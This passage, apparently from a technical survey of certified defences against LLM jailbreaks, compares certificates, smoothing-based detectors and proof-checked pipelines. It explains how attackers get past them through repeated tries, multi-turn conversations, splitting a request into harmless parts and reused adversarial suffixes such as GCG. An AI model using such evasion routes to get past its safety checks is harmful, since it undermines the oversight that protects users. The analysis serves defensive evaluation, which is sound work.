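The second and third assumptions support a check on contradictions. In Koomullil's example, a medical system recommends a drug and finds support for 95% of its claims, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the dose suits the patient's kidneys. This answer would pass a check that counts only support. The proved rule blocks an answer if the weight of its contradicted claims exceeds a limit. In a test on questions from HotpotQA, the rule caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A check based on text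 similarity wrongly blocked 26.6% of them when set to catch every contradiction. These figures come from version 5 of the test, after revisions to its hypotheses, so they are weaker evidence than results from a first attempt would be.

Taken literally, the second assumption requires the model to be right about every claim and every passage. No existing model is that accurate, as tests by Hoche and colleagues showed for a similar task. An auditor can use the list to decide which error rates to measure, but the theorem contains no error rate, so a measured error rate of 5% cannot be used to derive a weaker guarantee from it.

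Another theorem combines the stages of a pipeline. Each stage i tolerates a change of at most mᵢ in its input and magnifies smaller changes by a factor of at most gᵢ. The largest change that the whole pipeline tolerates is

B = minᵢ mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the first stage of a pipeline tolerates a change of 0.3 and doubles changes, the second tolerates 0.2 and triples them, and the third tolerates 0.9. A change of size x reaches the second stage as 2x and the third as 6x, so the limits on x are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.15. The pipeline tolerates the smallest of these, 0.1. Lean has checked the proof for two stages but not yet for an arbitrary number of stages.

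The most instructive test concerns an assistant that works with files. The model only proposes actions, and a small program carries them out if they meet conditions that a person has written. The proofs use no assumptions, not even Lean's basic axioms. The program blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. Koomullil had set a target of 95%. The program blocked no harmless actions. Every proof was correct, but the written conditions were incomplete, and the remaining third of the unsafe actions met them. A person can use the log of those actions to find which conditions to add.

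Koomullil intends the method for law, medicine, finance and similar uses where errors have serious consequences, not for open-ended generation. An essay, for example, has few steps that a program can check.

### Which inputs each guarantee covers

| Method | Inputs covered | What it proves | What must be true for it to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bound propagation | Every vector in a region near one input | The label or internal value stays within bounds | The region contains the attacker's texts and none with another meaning |
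| BEAVER | One prompt | Bounds on the probability that the answer obeys a rule | The rule captures the harm, and it shows within a few dozen tokens |
| Constrained decoding | All prompts | The output belongs to a permitted set | Every permitted output is acceptable whenever the model may choose it |
| Certificates over a distribution | Random prompts from a stated generator | An interval for the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Real prompts resemble the generated ones, and the judge is accurate |
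| Proof-carrying pipelines | All inputs, for the checked computation only | The computation meets its written conditions | The conditions are complete, and the models that feed it are right |

Methods that cover all prompts prove the least about content, while those that address harmful content directly cover only one prompt or an average. Some of these methods can be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 random prompts per task, each a request preceded by an adversarial instruction, and ran BEAVER on every one. They found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts about email addresses are risky for each of the five models. The verdict on each prompt is exact, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from sampling the prompts. This result shows that the models are at risk, but a low percentage would not have proved them safe, because an attacker needs only one prompt that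 works.

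## What does a certificate mean for a system in use?

Researchers compute certificates for requests they already know are harmful, usually from a test set such as AdvBench. A deployed system receives only the final prompt, and its operator doesn't know whether an attacker altered it or what the original request was.

### From the test set to an incoming prompt

The certificate can still protect the system, because it covers altered versions of a request in advance. Suppose a detector labels a test request harmful, and a certificate guarantees this label for up to two replaced words. The detector will then flag every version of that request with up to two words replaced, even if the operator has never heard of the request. Over a test set, these guarantees give a detection rate. In Pratap and colleagues' statement of the erase-and-check theorem, the method flags attacked prompts, on average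 over harmful requests, at least as often as its filter flags the clean ones. If the filter flags 92% of clean requests, the method will therefore flag at least 92% of attacked ones on average, provided that attackers start from similar requests and add no more than the permitted number of tokens.

The detector's result for a new prompt proves less. If the detector doesn't flag the prompt, no request with such a certificate is within two words of it. But the prompt may come from a harmful request that the detector misses, or from a certified one with three changed words. If the detector does flag the prompt, it may still be harmless, because these certificates don't limit false alarms.

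The operator could also compute a certificate for the incoming prompt. Suppose a majority vote over noisy copies labels the prompt harmless with a radius of two words. Every prompt within two words then gets the same label, so the attacker cannot have made this one by changing at most two words of a request that the system flags. The original may still be a harmful request that the system fails to flag. A fluent jailbreak that fools the detector on nearly every noisy copy would get a large radius for the label "harmless".

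The detectors of Chen and colleagues can't provide even this. They call a prompt harmless only if fewer than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. With 10% masking, a changed word is visible in 90% of the copies, and as far as the proof shows, the detector could flag all of them. The label "harmless" is therefore never certified against even a one-word change.

A certificate for one request proves nothing about a different request. The operator can only estimate how often new requests would be certified, and the requests used for that estimate should be a random sample of what attackers ask. Cheng and colleagues train on 80% of AdvBench and test on the remaining 20%, which they call out-of-distribution even though it comes from the same collection. At five changed tokens, they report certified accuracy of 88.1% for self-harm and 65.1% for chemical synthesis. Their proof doesn't support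 these radii, but a lower result for chemical synthesis is plausible because a technical request often depends on one or two words. An operator whose attackers mostly ask about chemistry should not rely on the overall average of 73.5%.

An average radius is even harder to use. With GPT-4o as the detector, Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. The largest possible radius at that setting is 4, so as few as 34% of the requests may withstand two replacements, if those requests withstand four and the other 66% withstand only one. They note that the radii are either 1 or 4, which would make 34% the actual figure, although the formula also allows 2 and 3.

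### Repeated tries

Attackers can send the same prompt repeatedly. If each answer is safe with probability 0.9 and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A vote helps if most of the altered copies lead to safe answers. The table uses the binomial formula of Robey and colleagues to work out the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries:

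| Share of copies that lead to a safe answer | One answer per try | Vote of ten copies per try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 18% | less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 99% | 12% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 60% | more than 99.9% | 97% |

Persistent attackers can still succeed. In the 90% row, someone who sends the prompt 5,000 times has about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

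An operator can plan for retries by dividing the acceptable risk by the number of tries. For a risk below 1% over 20 tries, each vote can have a failure probability of at most 0.0005. If 90% of the copies lead to a refusal, the theorem of Lin and colleagues requires 24 copies per vote, while the exact binomial formula requires only eight.

These figures assume that the prompt stays the same and that the system draws new random numbers each time. If the system always gives the same reply to the same prompt, resending it doesn't help an attacker, but adding a comma may change the reply. After a failure, attackers also keep the wording that came closest to working and change the rest, so 20 chosen prompts can be much more likely to succeed than 20 random draws.

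A worst-case certificate doesn't weaken as an attacker tries more prompts, because no prompt within the perturbation set changes the smoothed model's label. An attacker who stays within that set can succeed only if the system estimates the vote incorrectly.

Conversations give attackers more chances. If each answer is unsafe with probability at most δ, regardless of the earlier messages, then a conversation with n answers contains an unsafe one with probability at most nδ, whether or not the answers are independent. It is hard to guarantee δ regardless of the earlier messages, because they become part of the prompt and a certificate for a single message doesn't cover them. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, four models refused all the single-message attacks, but all four complied in some of the conversations.

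Even δ = 0 doesn't help if the attacker splits a request into harmless parts, like the ransomware components that Glukhov and colleagues describe. A useful certificate would have to cover a property of the whole conversation, with a judge that reads all of it. Even that certificate wouldn't cover an attacker who requests the parts from several accounts or from different companies' chatbots.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a detector wrongly stops 1% of ordinary messages, and its errors are independent, it interrupts 18% of conversations with 20 messages.

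### How many runs does a user need?

Chen and colleagues think users need to run a randomized defence only once, because if its average result is robust, most single results are correct too. This is true when the guaranteed average is close to 100%. With 10% masking, the guaranteed average is at most 10% after one word is changed, so a single run may miss the attack nine times out of ten.

Checking more copies would help. For a 99% chance of at least one flag, even a perfect detector may need 44 copies after one changed word, 459 after two, 4,603 after three and 46,050 after four. But the system can't block every prompt that gets a flag, because harmless prompts can get flags too. If the copies of a harmless prompt look harmful at a rate just below the threshold of 0.000046, then 46,050 copies will produce about two flags. The system has to estimate the rate at which a prompt's copies are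 flagged, which takes even more copies.

Image smoothing has a milder version of this problem. If 90% of the votes agree at σ = 0.5 and an attacker shifts the image by 0.6, just inside the certified radius, the certificate guarantees the original label only 53% of the votes. In the worst case, a vote over 100 noisy copies then returns the wrong label about 23% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 copies about 2% of the time. Refusing to answer when the count is close would prevent most of these errors, but an attacker could then cause refusals.

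The table compares the number of runs needed to certify one request with the number needed to answer one:

| Method | Runs to certify | Runs to serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking or replacing words (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | One, according to the paper, but tens of thousands to keep the guarantee at four words |
| Removing words (Cheng and colleagues) | 100,000 | Enough for a reliable majority |
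| Image noise on LLaVA | 100 to 10,000 | Enough for a reliable majority |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 1 run of the filter | 21 runs of the filter |
| SmoothLLM | None, because k is an assumption | 2 to 20 |

Published response times may leave out most of this computation. Cheng and colleagues report 1.95 seconds per request with their defence and 0.85 seconds without it. The 1.95 seconds can hardly include 100,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. It was probably measured using a vote of far fewer copies, which is more likely to return the wrong label than the vote in the certificate.

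Voting over a few copies of a prompt can stop known attacks, even when there are too few copies to prove robustness. With two copies per prompt, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on the type of noise. Lin and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for one run, 1.6 for two copies and 7.7 for ten. Their two-copy version let through at most 1% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. But Pratap and colleagues point out that even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that most copies would agree.

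An operator using SmoothLLM can end up running more queries than the attacker. GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, but the attacker can then reuse it, while SmoothLLM runs extra copies of every ordinary request. With 20 copies per request, the operator's extra queries exceed the attacker's total after about 13,500 requests. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears most of the computational burden, but they compare finding a suffix with answering a single prompt, which typically takes SmoothLLM 20 queries or fewer.

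A certificate applies to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and one noise setting. If the operator changes any of these, they have to certify each request again. For 50 requests, the method of Chen and colleagues takes 50 million runs.

### What happens to ordinary requests

Lin and colleagues measured how often models followed harmless instructions under each defence. The last column gives the success rate of PAIR, the attack that rewords requests. All figures are percentages.

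| Defence | Llama 2, instructions followed | Qwen2.5, instructions followed | Qwen2.5, PAIR attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6 | 61.6 | 32 |
| Erase-and-check | 17.2 | 34.4 | 6 |
| SmoothLLM | 17.0 | 31.3 | 24 |
| SemanticSmooth | 30.9 | 56.2 | 14 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 33.6 | 58.0 | 10 |

SmoothLLM roughly halves the number of instructions that Qwen2.5 follows and stops only a quarter of the PAIR attacks that would otherwise succeed. In one of the paper's examples of a missed instruction, the prompt asks for a letter in all lowercase, the noise alters the word "all", and the model writes with ordinary capitals.

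Kumar and colleagues' published version of erase-and-check never changes the prompt that the chatbot answers. If Lin and colleagues used that version, the filter must have refused about 44% of the harmless instructions that Qwen2.5 would have followed. But they attribute the drop in instructions followed to disruption of the prompt, so their version may have passed a shortened prompt to the model.

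The disrupt-and-rectify method keeps most of the quality because it uses the altered copies only for the vote. If a request passes the vote, the paper's formula has the model answer the attacker's original question, but a deployed system has only the prompt it received. So if an attack wrongly passes the vote, the model receives it unaltered.

Certifying a larger radius can reduce performance much more. To withstand six changed words, the method of Cheng and colleagues has to hide so much of the message that its exam score falls to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Domain certification has a similar trade-off.

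A chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect certificate with an infinite certified radius, because its output never changes and is never harmful. Robey and colleagues call this a trivial defence, and require a good defence to stop attacks while preserving the ability to write realistic text.

Chen and colleagues require their detector to raise no false alarms, because otherwise it could flag every prompt and have an infinite radius. As the masking rate approaches 100%, harmful and harmless prompts become indistinguishable, so a detector that must not flag harmless prompts cannot flag harmful ones either. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the average radius for word replacement fell from 1.82 tokens at 10% masking to zero at the highest rate.

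A certificate is hard to judge without knowing how often the system refuses good requests. Pratap and colleagues did not measure this rate for the single-message defences in their audit.

### Reading a published claim

Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that they certify GPT-4o "against *any possible attack*", with an average radius of 2.02 tokens. The table checks this claim against seven questions that apply to any certificate.

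| Question | Answer for this claim |
| --- | --- |
| What property does it guarantee? | A detector flags more than a threshold share of noisy copies. The chatbot's answer is not part of the guarantee. |
| Who judges the property? | GPT-4o, which labels each copy "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Which changes may the attacker make? | Replacing tokens, up to a number that differs between requests. Insertions and deletions are outside the guarantee. |
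| What does it assume about attacks? | Nothing beyond the limit on replacements |
| What is the confidence level? | 99% for each request. For 50 independent certificates, the chance that all are sound could be as low as about 60%. |
| How many tries does it cover? | Any number, if the system knows the exact share of flagged copies. One run may catch only one attack in 22,000. |
| How many good requests does the system refuse? | None in tests on ordinary questions. The threshold comes from 100,000 noisy copies without a false alarm. |

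"Any possible attack" is accurate for attacks that replace no more tokens in a request than its radius allows. Based on the published average, an operator could claim that, for at least a third of the test requests, the detector would still flag at least one in 22,000 noisy copies even if an attacker replaced any two tokens.
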